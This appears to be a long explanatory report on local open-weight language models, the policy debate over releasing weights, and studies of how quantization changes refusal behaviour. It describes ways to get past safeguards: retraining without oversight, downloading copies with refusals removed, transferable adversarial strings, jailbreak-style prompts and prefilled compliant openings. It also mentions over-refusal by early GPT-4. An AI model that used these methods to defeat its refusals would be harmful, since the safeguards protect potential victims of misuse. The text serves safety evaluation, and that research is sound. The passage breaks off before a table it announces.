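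A model's refusals remain after a download because the training that produced them changed the weights. OpenAI reported that human trainers first rewarded GPT-4 for refusing certain kinds of request. A GPT-4 classifier then sorted the model's answers into categories from a written list, such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, since an early version had refused too much.

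According to OpenAI, this and other training made GPT-4 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. The company warned that people could still trick the model, and that abilities from its original training, including writing harmful text, "remain latent". It therefore also recommended usage policies and monitoring, whereas a local copy has only the trained refusals.

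Those refusals are also easier to defeat on a user's own computer. Someone who keeps trying different wordings on a hosted model risks a ban, but the owner of a local copy can try as often as they like. The owner can also train the model further without anyone checking the training examples, whereas providers that offer this training through an API can inspect the examples a customer sends, as Seger and colleagues noted. People who lack the skill to retrain a model can download a version that someone else has altered.

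A local model's refusal may still stop a curious child or an adult acting on impulse, but it won't stop a determined user for long. GPT4All may have rarely refused requests, since Nomic had removed refusals from its training data.

A provider's control also depends on where people run the model. Kapoor and colleagues distinguished three places: the user's own machine, a rented general-purpose computer, and a service that specializes in hosting models. The specialized service knows which model it is running and can cooperate with the developer. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, added that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests work. Quantization weakens this remaining control by letting people run more models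 at home.

Some developers publish models without using a website that could take them down. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its model Mixtral 8x7B as a torrent.

### Laws, laboratories and spam filters

Fraud and building a biological weapon are crimes whether or not the offender used a chatbot. NTIA listed practical obstacles to making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including the need for expertise, laboratory equipment and materials. These laws and obstacles are the same whether a company hosts the model or a user runs it locally.

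One of OpenAI's outside testers connected GPT-4 to chemistry software and tried to buy a compound that it proposed. The search had started from a leukaemia drug, not from anything dangerous. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the compound arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the supplier knew that the tester worked at a university or had made a mistake. The supplier could have made the same check, and the same mistake, if the tester had used a local model.

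Spam filters can catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it, as Kapoor and colleagues observed. Such defences work only once someone uses the text, whereas the provider of a hosted model could act earlier. Police investigating the fraud can't ask a provider for records of a model that ran on the suspect's laptop.

### Privacy, access and research

Nomic released GPT4All in full knowledge that people could misuse it. In their history of the project, Anand and colleagues acknowledged that malicious users might generate dangerous content, and gave instructions for building bioweapons as their example. They weighed this against the risk of leaving the technology to "a limited number of increasingly secretive research groups", and chose to make it "as widely available as possible". (The sentence in which they compare the two risks is garbled. As printed, it concerns the "risk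 of focusing on the benefits" of language models, where they presumably meant concentrating the benefits in a few hands.)

They did not try to estimate either risk. Their complaint about secrecy was fair, since OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the company's monitoring in general terms but included almost nothing about how it had built the model. GPT4All did less to reduce concentration. It gave many people a model to use, but Nomic still depended on Meta and OpenAI for the expensive training. Kapoor and colleagues saw a similar limit to open-weight models in general, which they thought helped smaller companies build products, though few organizations could afford to train one. They estimated that the GPU time for Meta's Llama 2 models alone would have cost about $6 million.

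The benefit to privacy was more definite. OpenAI's 30-day record helped it find abusers, but it also contained the text of every other API customer. A hospital that wants to summarize patient notes may not be allowed to send them to another company. Kapoor and colleagues and NTIA both named health care and finance as fields where local models were useful for this reason. A local program keeps patient notes hidden from the provider, but it also hides a fraudster's drafts because it can't distinguish between the two users.

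GPT4All also reached people OpenAI did not serve. Anand and colleagues gave the example of Italy, where the authorities had banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns in the spring of 2023. Anyone there who had the GPT4All file could use it, even without an internet connection, as could people OpenAI had banned for abuse.

Researchers benefited because they could examine and keep the weights. In their first report, Anand and colleagues hoped that GPT4All would speed up research on alignment (making models do what people intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside them). Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that companies regularly retire their hosted models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. Safety filters also prevent some legitimate studies, such as simulations of online behaviour that include toxic posts. The Berkeley study that found ChatGPT's imitators had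 learned little from it also depended on having LLaMA's weights.

Researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and Vicuna-7B, another local model, to develop a method of finding strings of characters that made models obey requests they would normally refuse. Some of these strings also worked on the hosted models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Seger and colleagues counted this among the dangers of publishing weights, because attackers could use one open model to find weaknesses in others. The providers of the hosted models also learned from the research about a flaw that an attacker might have found first.

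### The case for holding some models back

In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg of 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called open source software and data "an extraordinary resource" for science, and worried that a few companies might come to dominate AI. But they wrote that, at least for the time being, companies could update and control centralized models more effectively after abuse, whereas LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors". They asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API or in a restricted environment instead.

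The senators had little evidence of harm from LLaMA. Apart from Alpaca's bad answers, they mentioned only that people had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. Their more serious examples came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and ChatGPT, a hosted model. They also wrote that pornographic deepfakes featured women 96% of the time, but the 96% in the headline they cited was the share of online deepfake videos that were pornographic.

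LLaMA wrote the senators' scam message, which ChatGPT had refused to write, but a hosted LLaMA with no filter would have written it too. The senators also predicted misuse, writing that "it is easy to imagine" spammers adopting LLaMA.

Supporters of open source saw the letter as a threat, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. The following month Meta released Llama 2 for public download under a licence that let most companies use it commercially.

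Later that year, Seger and colleagues, most of whom worked at research institutes, made a more careful case for restriction, largely concerning future models. They thought open release had done more good than harm so far, and that existing models were "arguably" below the threshold for the most extreme risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. They were concerned about models that could match or outperform people at a wide range of mental tasks, and advised developers and governments to assume that the next generation might be capable enough.

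Seger and colleagues expected openness to help less with such models than it had with ordinary software. When people find a flaw in an open source program, they can often fix it and share the correction. Finding flaws in a model takes more time and money, fixing them is seldom simple, and many products built on the model may never receive the fix. An attacker can also disable the safeguards and train the model to do new things. Seger and colleagues wrote that "there is no 'undo' function" if this goes badly.

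They recommended releasing some models in stages instead, and giving approved researchers and auditors access without publishing the weights. They expected more leaks like LLaMA's, because the files are fairly small and easy to share. Researchers who work through an API never have the file, so they can't leak it, but they are also limited in what they can study.

Some of the evidence cited for urgency came from Anthropic, which had tested its model Claude with biosecurity experts. The company thought the effect of such models on biological misuse was "likely small today" but could become real "in the next two to three years, rather than five or more", or roughly 2025 or 2026.

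Seger and colleagues didn't expect restricting a model's release to work forever. Training a model as capable as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 but, in theory, about $450,000 by September 2022, so other developers could eventually make their own. They also thought a model too risky to release at first might become safe later, as society's defences improved.

### Measuring the added risk

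Kapoor and colleagues objected that studies of misuse rarely asked what open models added to existing dangers. If a model explains something about a pathogen that is also on Wikipedia, it has added little. They called the difference marginal risk, meaning the additional harm from open models compared with closed ones or with existing tools such as web search. To measure it, they proposed six steps:

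1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies against these steps, including Seger and colleagues' work on cyberattacks, and judged six of them incomplete. This didn't mean the studies were wrong, only that they did not show on their own that open models had increased the risk. Kapoor and colleagues also cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. (Several of the 25 authors worked for organizations that publish or distribute open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face.)

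Their own assessment varied greatly by type of misuse. They thought open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the models too. That conclusion depended on a prediction that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders.

Kapoor and colleagues found that open image generators added considerably to the risk of sexual images being made of real people without their consent. Users could adapt these models to depict a particular person, and many of the models ran on an iPhone or a MacBook. Several cases had already caused clear harm. Since it was too late to withdraw the models, Kapoor and colleagues recommended action against versions adapted for this purpose and against the spread of the images. This was the best evidence at the time that a model on a personal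 computer could do harm that no provider could stop, although it concerned image generators rather than chat models.

NTIA also used marginal risk in its report, which President Biden had ordered in October 2023. The agency counted a risk only if open models posed more of it than closed ones, more than other technology or smaller models, and more than the open models already available. It included the last condition because a government can't undo a release, only influence later ones.

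This way of measuring can hide a gradual increase. If each new open model made a certain crime 5% easier than the one before, every release would seem to add little, but after twenty releases the crime would be more than two and a half times as easy. NTIA saw part of the problem and warned that the existence of unsafe models did not make it wise to release another.

NTIA reported that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information on the internet did. It added that future models might, especially if developers trained them on specialized data or greatly improved their multi-step reasoning. In a summary published on 30 July 2024, the agency advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict the weights of current models (NTIA, 2024).

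NTIA acknowledged that, under this advice, evidence of danger might appear only after a dangerous model had been released. It suggested watching the most capable closed models for early signs, because open ones were likely to catch up within months or years. The comparisons that Kapoor and colleagues wanted were also slow to arrive. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

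Both sides agreed that nobody could take back published weights, but they differed, mainly on what to do while the evidence was incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues wanted proof of added risk before drawing conclusions about danger. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess a highly capable model before releasing it, because a mistake would be permanent.

### GPT4All as a test case

In its inquiry, NTIA considered only models with at least 10 billion weights that were also good at dangerous tasks. The first version of GPT4All, with fewer than 7 billion, was too small. GPT4All Snoozy had 13 billion but was hardly capable enough at those tasks to qualify.

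GPT4All was unlikely to produce usable instructions for a bioweapon, the danger that Anand and colleagues mentioned. OpenAI had asked experts to test whether GPT-4, a far stronger model, could help with unconventional weapons. They found that it could save a person without scientific training some time finding public information, but its answers were often vague, impractical or wrong, especially when the experts asked for several steps. GPT4All contained little more knowledge than LLaMA 7B and failed to describe leg raises correctly, so its instructions for a weapon would have been even less reliable.

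Fraud was a more realistic concern. GPT-4 was good at drafting deceptive emails when the tester supplied facts about the target, and NTIA thought that open models might help attackers most in the near term with phishing and similar deception. GPT4All could write a plausible letter in fluent English, and nobody would suspend the user for it. But people could write such letters without a model, ChatGPT wrote better ones for anyone who got past its refusals, and the victim's spam filter worked as before. The added risk was probably small but not zero.

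Nobody could measure misuse of local copies, because running the model locally kept users' conversations private and so hid any misuse. OpenAI could count the accounts it suspended, whereas Nomic saw only the conversations that users chose to share. The senators, writing ten weeks after GPT4All came out, mentioned no harm from it. That is weak evidence that there was none, since a fraud victim would seldom know which program had written the letter that deceived them.

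Nobody can recall the GPT4All model released in March 2023, but its weak abilities, which are the same today as they were then, limit the damage it can do. People can train it further or connect it to other software, but they would do better to start from a newer model. Nobody can recall llama.cpp or Nomic's chat program either, and both were built to run other developers' models, so a user could replace GPT4All with a much more capable model and still have no provider monitoring its use.

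## More capable models on personal computers, 2024 to 2026

In 2023, people could run a local model by typing commands into llama.cpp or installing a chat program such as GPT4All, but either way the model was much weaker than ChatGPT. By late 2026, millions of people had programs that could download and start a model in a few minutes. Some models that fit on an ordinary laptop now score far higher on difficult science questions than the 2023 version of GPT-4 did.

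### Ollama, LM Studio and the move to Hugging Face

Jeffrey Morgan and Michael Chiang released Ollama in July 2023. When a user requests a model by name, Ollama downloads the quantized weights from an online library and runs them with llama.cpp's code. Other programs on the computer can then send requests to the model. LM Studio, a desktop application with a chat window, also relies on llama.cpp. Because llama.cpp already handled inference, the makers of both programs could focus on the catalogue and the interface. Ollama had nearly 9 million users by July 2026, when it raised $65 million.

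Because so many programs share llama.cpp's code, GGUF became the usual format for local models. Once someone converts a new model to GGUF, the same file works in any program whose copy of llama.cpp is recent enough. The main alternative on Macs is MLX, Apple's library, which Ollama began to support in March 2026. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 4-bit files in GGUF or MLX format had become standard by mid-2024.

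Ollama now offers hosted models as well as local ones. When a user picks a hosted model, Ollama sends the conversation to a data centre.

On 20 February 2026, Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face. Willison (2026) quoted two aims from the announcement. The first was "single-click" integration with Transformers, the Hugging Face library that most developers use when they release a language model. llama.cpp needs its own code for each new type of model, so closer integration could shorten the wait before a new release runs on a laptop. The second was to make the software easier for casual users to install, which the team had mostly left to Ollama and LM Studio. Willison was optimistic because he thought Hugging Face had looked after Transformers well.

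The move put the most widely used local inference program and a major site for downloading models under the same company. Hugging Face can remove a file from its site, but llama.cpp has a permissive open source licence, so anyone who disliked a change to the program could continue from an earlier version.

On 13 November 2026 the llama.cpp team announced version 1.0.0. In *llama.cpp v1.0.0*, Bevenius (2026) described a program for everything from home computers to company servers, and for models that handle more than text. Gerganov's goal in the first README had been only to run a model on a MacBook.

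Local models still often performed worse than they should have. In March 2026 Gerganov warned that what people saw was very probably "still broken in some subtle way". He mostly blamed the software around the model, including chat templates, which arrange a conversation into the single text the model reads. If a program misplaces the markers between turns, a good model can give poor answers, and the user may blame the model or its quantization. Different groups write the different parts, so nobody checks the whole chain. Published test scores usually come from carefully configured hosted copies, and a home user may get worse results.

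### What became of GPT4All

GPT4All did not keep up. Nomic released version 3.0, with a redesigned chat window, in July 2024. Version 3.8.0 added support for the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and version 3.10.0, released on 24 February 2025, seems to have been the last.

Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open source projects, recorded no change to GPT4All's code between 19 March and early May 2025. In January 2026, SourcePulse's *gpt4all by nomic-ai* listed the last change as five months old. It showed no proposed changes in the previous 30 days, although users had reported six problems in that time. In May, a review by aifoss.dev (2026) said the project "ships updates regularly", but still treated version 3.10.0, released 15 months earlier, as the latest.

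The evidence suggests that Nomic no longer maintains GPT4All, but the company has not withdrawn it. In March 2026 Nomic's website still promoted the program, under the heading *Your Private and Local AI Chatbot*, alongside a newer platform for project teams.

An unmaintained program can load fewer and fewer new models. According to Nomic AI's release notes for GPT4All v3.8.0, earlier versions could not load the R1 distillations based on Alibaba's Qwen models because the program lacked Qwen's rules for splitting text. Version 3.10.0 presumably fails in the same way with many models from 2026. It should still run older files, including the 4.66 GB Q4_0 copy of Llama 3 8B used in the README's sample code.

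### DeepSeek-R1's worked answers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working, often at great length, and checks it for mistakes before answering. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output.

The method was basically the one Nomic had used, but R1's answers included the intermediate steps and corrections, while a typical GPT-3.5-Turbo reply contained a result and perhaps a short explanation. A student model can imitate such steps on problems that were not in its training data. Writing them out also gives it more computation, since the program runs the whole model again for every token.

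| | GPT4All, 2023 | R1 distillations, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | GPT-3.5-Turbo, a hosted model | DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model |
| Teacher's terms | No use of output to develop competing models | MIT licence, distillation expressly allowed |
| Training examples | 437,605 ordinary answers | About 800,000, mostly worked solutions |
| Student sizes (weights) | 7 billion | 1.5 to 70 billion |

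The teacher's licence removed the conflict with OpenAI's terms that had hung over GPT4All. Students built on Llama still had to follow Meta's licence.

GPT4All had scored 0.7 points below untuned LLaMA 7B on common-sense tests, but the models distilled from R1 did much better. The research group Epoch AI collected scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

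| Model | Date | Weights | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | September 2024 | 33 billion | 47 | 70 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen2.5 32B | January 2025 | 33 billion | 62 | 74 |
| s1.1-32B | February 2025 | 33 billion | 63.6 | |
| Updated R1 distilled into Qwen3 8B | May 2025 | 8.2 billion | 61 | 74 |
| GPT-4 (hosted) | June 2023 | | 31 | |
| GPT-4o (hosted) | May 2024 | | 49 | 74 |
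| o1 (hosted) | December 2024 | | 75 | 84 |

The 15-point gain on GPQA Diamond is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison is stricter than the one for GPT4All because the baseline, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, is Alibaba's own assistant rather than an untuned base model.

The result for s1.1-32B suggests that the gain came from knowledge the base model already had. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained a Qwen2.5 model on only 1,000 worked solutions, and it scored about as well on GPQA Diamond as DeepSeek's distilled model, which had learned from roughly 800 times as many. A thousand examples are too few to teach much physics or chemistry, but they can show a model how to use what it knows. Gudibande and colleagues had explained the limits of imitation in the same way in 2023. Qwen2.5 had more knowledge to use than LLaMA 7B because it had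 learned from up to 18 trillion tokens of text, compared with about a trillion. DeepSeek's larger set of examples may still have helped on other kinds of task.

The 8-billion-weight model of May 2025 nearly matched January's 32-billion-weight one on both tests. A typical Q4_K_M file of it averages 4.84 bits per weight and takes about 5 GB, so it fits on the 16 GB laptops people used to run LLaMA in 2023. The model scored almost twice as high on GPQA Diamond as the 2023 version of GPT-4. The published score is not for a 4-bit copy, which might do slightly worse.

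Reasoning models are slow on a home computer. Epoch AI notes that they can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which takes 17 minutes at 20 tokens per second. The cache of keys and values also grows with the text. For a model that just fits on a gaming graphics card, Epoch AI estimates that the cache would grow from about 6 GiB to 15 GiB.

### What fits on a laptop in 2026

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* follows the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout the period. The scores are from version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. In May 2024 the best such model was Llama 3 70B, with a score of 10. These were some of the choices two years later:

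| Model | Weights in total | Weights used per token | File size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 80.8 GB | 47 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 15 GB | 46 |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 19 GB | 43 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 31 billion | 17 GB | 39 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 63 GB | 33 |

Three of these are mixture-of-experts models. Many of their layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. The whole file should still be in memory, but the processor reads only the chosen experts. This suits a laptop with plenty of memory but limited memory bandwidth. With a 4-bit Llama 3 70B, the processor has to read about 40 GB per token, and a MacBook with an M4 Max chip generates 8 to 12 tokens per second. The gpt-oss-120B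 file is larger, but the processor reads less than 3 GB of it per token, and the same MacBook generates 40 to 60 tokens per second.

Qwen3.6 27B uses all its weights for every token, but it is small enough to run on much cheaper machines. At 4.84 bits per weight it takes about 16 GB, so it needs a computer with perhaps 24 or 32 GB of memory. The M5 Max chip of 2026 can read 614 GB per second, which limits the model to about 38 tokens per second. On the M2 in Karpathy's 2023 example, the limit would be six tokens per second, so an answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take almost an hour.

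The article concludes that local intelligence doubled every 10.7 months, but a composite of test scores has no natural unit, so a model that scores 20 is not twice as intelligent as one that scores 10. The scores also come from full-precision hosted copies of the models. The article estimates that 4-bit quantization usually lowers a score by one to three points, and that the mostly 2-bit file of DeepSeek V4 Flash would lose slightly more, which could easily erase that model's one-point lead.

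The article's timeline also leaves out the R1 distillations, which were two months old by March 2025. For that month it picks Llama 3.3 70B, with a score of 14, and it attributes the jump to 33 that August to mixture-of-experts models. On an earlier version of the index, Epoch AI lists the 32-billion-weight R1 distillation at 41 and Qwen2.5 32B Instruct at 26. Much of the improvement probably came from reasoning, and earlier than the article's timeline shows.

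In August 2026 the investor Tunguz reported that Qwen3.8-27B, a newer Qwen model of the same size, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion weights. (Artificial Analysis revises the index, so the 52 may not be comparable with the 46 for Qwen3.6.) Tunguz's explanation is that a large model has memorized more and can answer directly, while a small one makes up for its missing knowledge by reasoning longer. If so, small models should do best on tests that reward reasoning and worst on tests of obscure facts.

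### How far local models lag behind hosted ones

Reports that open models are "three months behind" refer to models of any size. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model had first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

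These figures depend on the day they are measured. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, the lag was 64 days, and it grew daily because nobody released a better open-weight model. Raschka found that the lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, so the gap has no clear trend. Raschka also pointed out that companies may have had private models at the same level earlier.

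Averages over a longer period are slightly higher. Epoch AI put open models' average lag since January 2026 at four months, using its own index of capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models could complete. The type of test seems to matter more than the method. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Some open models may therefore be less capable than they appear on public tests.

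Hardly anyone can run the leading open-weight models at home. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, which would take about 665 GB at 4.84 bits each. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, apparently needs about 500 GiB even in its smallest quantized version. Most people use these models through a hosting company, which can keep records and close accounts. An organization can avoid this by running the models on its own servers.

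The best measurement for home hardware is Epoch AI's study of models that fit on a single gaming graphics card. Epoch AI assumed 4-bit weights and left room for the cache and some working memory, which limited models to about 28 billion weights on Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the RTX 5090, a card that cost under $2,500. It then fitted one trend line to the best models within the limit and another to the best models overall, and measured the gap between them.

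| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 months |

The lag is longest when people judge the answers. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer than the test scores indicate. But the study excluded models too large for the card's own memory. The owner of a 128 GB MacBook can choose from more models and might be less far behind.

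Epoch AI's data end in August 2025, and there seems to be no equivalent study for 2026. Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.2 have close scores, which does not suggest that small models are falling further behind large open-weight ones. If the lag was still six to twelve months in December 2026, a good home computer could run models that match the best hosted ones from some time between December 2025 and June 2026.

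### The argument that local models were too weak to matter

In 2023, local models were too weak to justify most fears about them. This was partly because of the models and partly because of the computers they ran on, and it was reasonable to suppose that a laptop would never run a dangerous model.

Local models are no longer so weak that they can all be assumed harmless. An 8-billion-weight model on an ordinary laptop now beats the 2023 version of GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. This doesn't show that the model could help someone build a weapon, because it could pick the right answers without being able to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. But anyone who still considers local models harmless has to argue that the best hosted models of about a year ago were harmless too.

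The lag also gives some warning of danger, and NTIA had suggested watching closed models for early signs of it. Based on the 2026 figures, if a developer found a dangerous ability in a new hosted model, open-weight models might have it about four months later, and models that run on home computers would probably follow within a year. That is enough time to fix vulnerable software or warn likely targets, but not to pass most laws.

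Small models may stay weaker for longest at tasks that depend on detailed knowledge, because a 16 GB file can store only a limited amount of it. Programs such as Ollama partly make up for this by letting a model search the web. The search company then receives the queries, so the user loses some of the privacy of running a model locally.

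## Whether a quantized copy still refuses harmful requests

Developers usually test a chat model's refusals at full precision, typically 16 bits per weight. People who run the model at home mostly use a 4-bit copy, often made by a volunteer with a single command. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, points out that people assume the original's test results apply to the copy and rarely check them again. Kurt compared formats and found that rounding changed how a model phrased its answers, which gives some reason to check, but Kurt did not test refusals.

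Several studies in 2025 and 2026 tested whether quantized models still refuse harmful requests. Some quantized copies refused as often as the original, some refused far less often, and a few refused more often.

### Quality and refusal in 51 builds

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined whether a quantized copy that still writes well can be trusted to refuse harmful requests as before. The study compared six small models from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, the largest with about 7 billion weights, in llama.cpp's formats and in AWQ and GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to determine how to round the weights. This made 51 combinations of model and format, six of which served as references for the other 45.

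Each build answered 735 prompts that tested quality and 468 that tested safety. The quality prompts included summaries, questions and programming tasks, and software measured how closely the answers resembled reference texts and how coherent they were. The safety prompts included harmful requests, attempts to get around refusals, and questions that invite falsehoods or prejudice.

In nine builds, quality rose or fell by less than 2 percentage points while the refusal rate fell by at least 10. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, and their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. The GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B lost the most refusals, yet its similarity to the reference texts rose by 8 points. Someone who checked only quality would have concluded that quantization had improved it. (The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost quality and refusals together, so a quality check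 would have caught those.)

| Format | Builds | Quality held, refusal fell | Rejected after all safety checks | Largest change in judged refusal, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.36 |

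For the last column, another language model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, judged which answers were refusals. In Q4_K_M, the format many people download, the refusal rate never changed by more than 2.73 percentage points. That would be six requests if the test had 220, as the percentages suggest. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds, without saying which one or why, and recommended Q5_K_M as the cautious minimum.

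There were some losses, but their exact size is less certain. The figures for the nine builds seem to come from a program that searched for typical refusal phrases, because they include a loss of 13.64 points for one Q3_K_S build, while Gemma's count showed no change above 8.18 points in that format. Such a program misses refusals worded unusually, and Kadadekar found that damaged builds began their refusals in more varied ways. For the Q4_K_M build of Mistral 7B, the program's count and Gemma's differed by 65 points.

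Wording can't explain the largest losses, though, since Gemma's labels also showed changes of more than 50 points in AWQ and GPTQ. A second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers, and its labels matched Gemma's on 90% of them. No human annotators checked either judge's labels.

### Why quality scores miss lost refusals

Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure, making 36 pairs, and compared how the two changed as a model lost precision. For every pair, the two measures rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. A rule that worked for one model would therefore have been wrong for another, and averaging over all six models would have hidden these differences.

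Part of the reason is that quality scores average over a lot of text, while a refusal can depend on a few tokens at the start of a reply. Suppose a model gives a 55% probability to a token that begins a refusal and 45% to one that begins an answer. If rounding swaps the two probabilities, a program that always picks the most likely token will answer the request. If the refusal token were one of 300 tokens in a reference text, the same swap would raise the text's perplexity by less than 0.1%.

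Exam accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a quantized model still refuses harmful requests, either. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy at 4 bits better than any other model on one multiple-choice medical exam, but its refusal rate fell the most, by 17.8%, on a separate test with harmful medical requests.

Kadadekar also built an index from the wording of refusals, such as how many different openings a build used, to try to give a quicker warning. It flagged all ten of the worst builds (the nine that met the definition and one that narrowly missed it) and put 23 of the 45 builds in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar had tuned the index on these same builds. Anyone using it must also still run the harmful requests and collect the answers, so it saves only the work of judging them.

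### Two models that moved in opposite directions

Kadadekar's results could suggest that quantization reduces refusals, more in some formats than in others. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports a less regular pattern in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Kaya wrote down the main tests and the rules for interpreting them before collecting the data, though in a private repository rather than a public registry. The 4-bit copies came from mlx-lm, a program for Apple computers, which by default stores a scale and an offset for each group of 64 weights, bringing the total to 4.5 bits per weight.

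An 8-bit copy of each model served as a comparison. It predicted reference text practically as well as the original, but it worded most of its replies differently, and the judge's verdict changed for 3 to 10% of the requests. Some replies changed from refusal to compliance and about as many changed the other way, so the overall refusal rate stayed the same. A single request that the original refused and the quantized model answered is therefore very weak evidence that quantization reduced refusals overall. Kaya looked only at the net change in the refusal rate, using the same requests for both versions.

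In one setting, the models received 400 requests worded to get around refusals. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. Only the original complied with 54 of the requests, and only the 4-bit copy complied with 13. The 8-bit copy stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the original.

The copy had not become better at recognizing harm. It also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the same roundabout style, compared with 9.5% for the original, while it refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as before. (Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.)

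In the other setting, Kaya supplied the opening of a compliant reply and measured how often the model continued into harmful content. The judge, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, found that the original Qwen2.5-3B did so on 18.0% of 562 requests and the 4-bit copy on 24.2%. Kaya also labelled 800 replies by hand without knowing which version had written them. Based on these labels, the increase was 19 percentage points rather than the judge's 6, with a confidence interval from 6 to 33.

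Kaya and the judge disagreed mostly about replies that the test had cut off after 128 tokens. Kaya counted a reply as harmful if it had clearly begun to comply, while the judge usually did so only if the reply contained the harmful content itself. The rate of harmful replies had gone up by both counts.

Llama-3.2-3B shifted only when it had to begin the reply itself, and Qwen2.5-3B clearly shifted only when Kaya supplied the opening. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting.

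Kaya then tested Q4_K_M in the two cases where compliance had shifted in the default 4-bit copy. Compliance fell by 1.2 points in Qwen2.5-3B and rose by 2.5 in Llama-3.2-3B, and both changes were small enough to be chance. These results agree with Kadadekar's for the format. Q4_K_M may still have an effect, since the interval for Llama-3.2-3B extends to an increase of 6 points.

### Real rounding errors and random ones of the same size

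A change in refusals after quantization has two possible explanations. A model's refusals might be so sensitive that any disturbance of its weights, including rounding, shifts them in a certain direction. Or the change might depend on exactly which weights rounding moved up and which it moved down. To tell these explanations apart, Kaya disturbed the weights as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in other patterns.

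If W stands for the original weights and E for the rounding errors, the 4-bit copy has the weights W + E. A weight of 0.33 that comes back as 0.30, for example, has an error of −0.03. Kaya built several other models at full precision:

- W − E, which reverses every error, so that 0.33 becomes 0.36
- three models in which Kaya shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights
- three models with random noise, scaled to match the size of the real errors in each row of a matrix
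- W + ½E and W + 2E, which halve and double the real errors

The table shows how many percentage points each added to or took from the share of requests the model complied with. For each model, it uses the setting in which the 4-bit copy had shifted.

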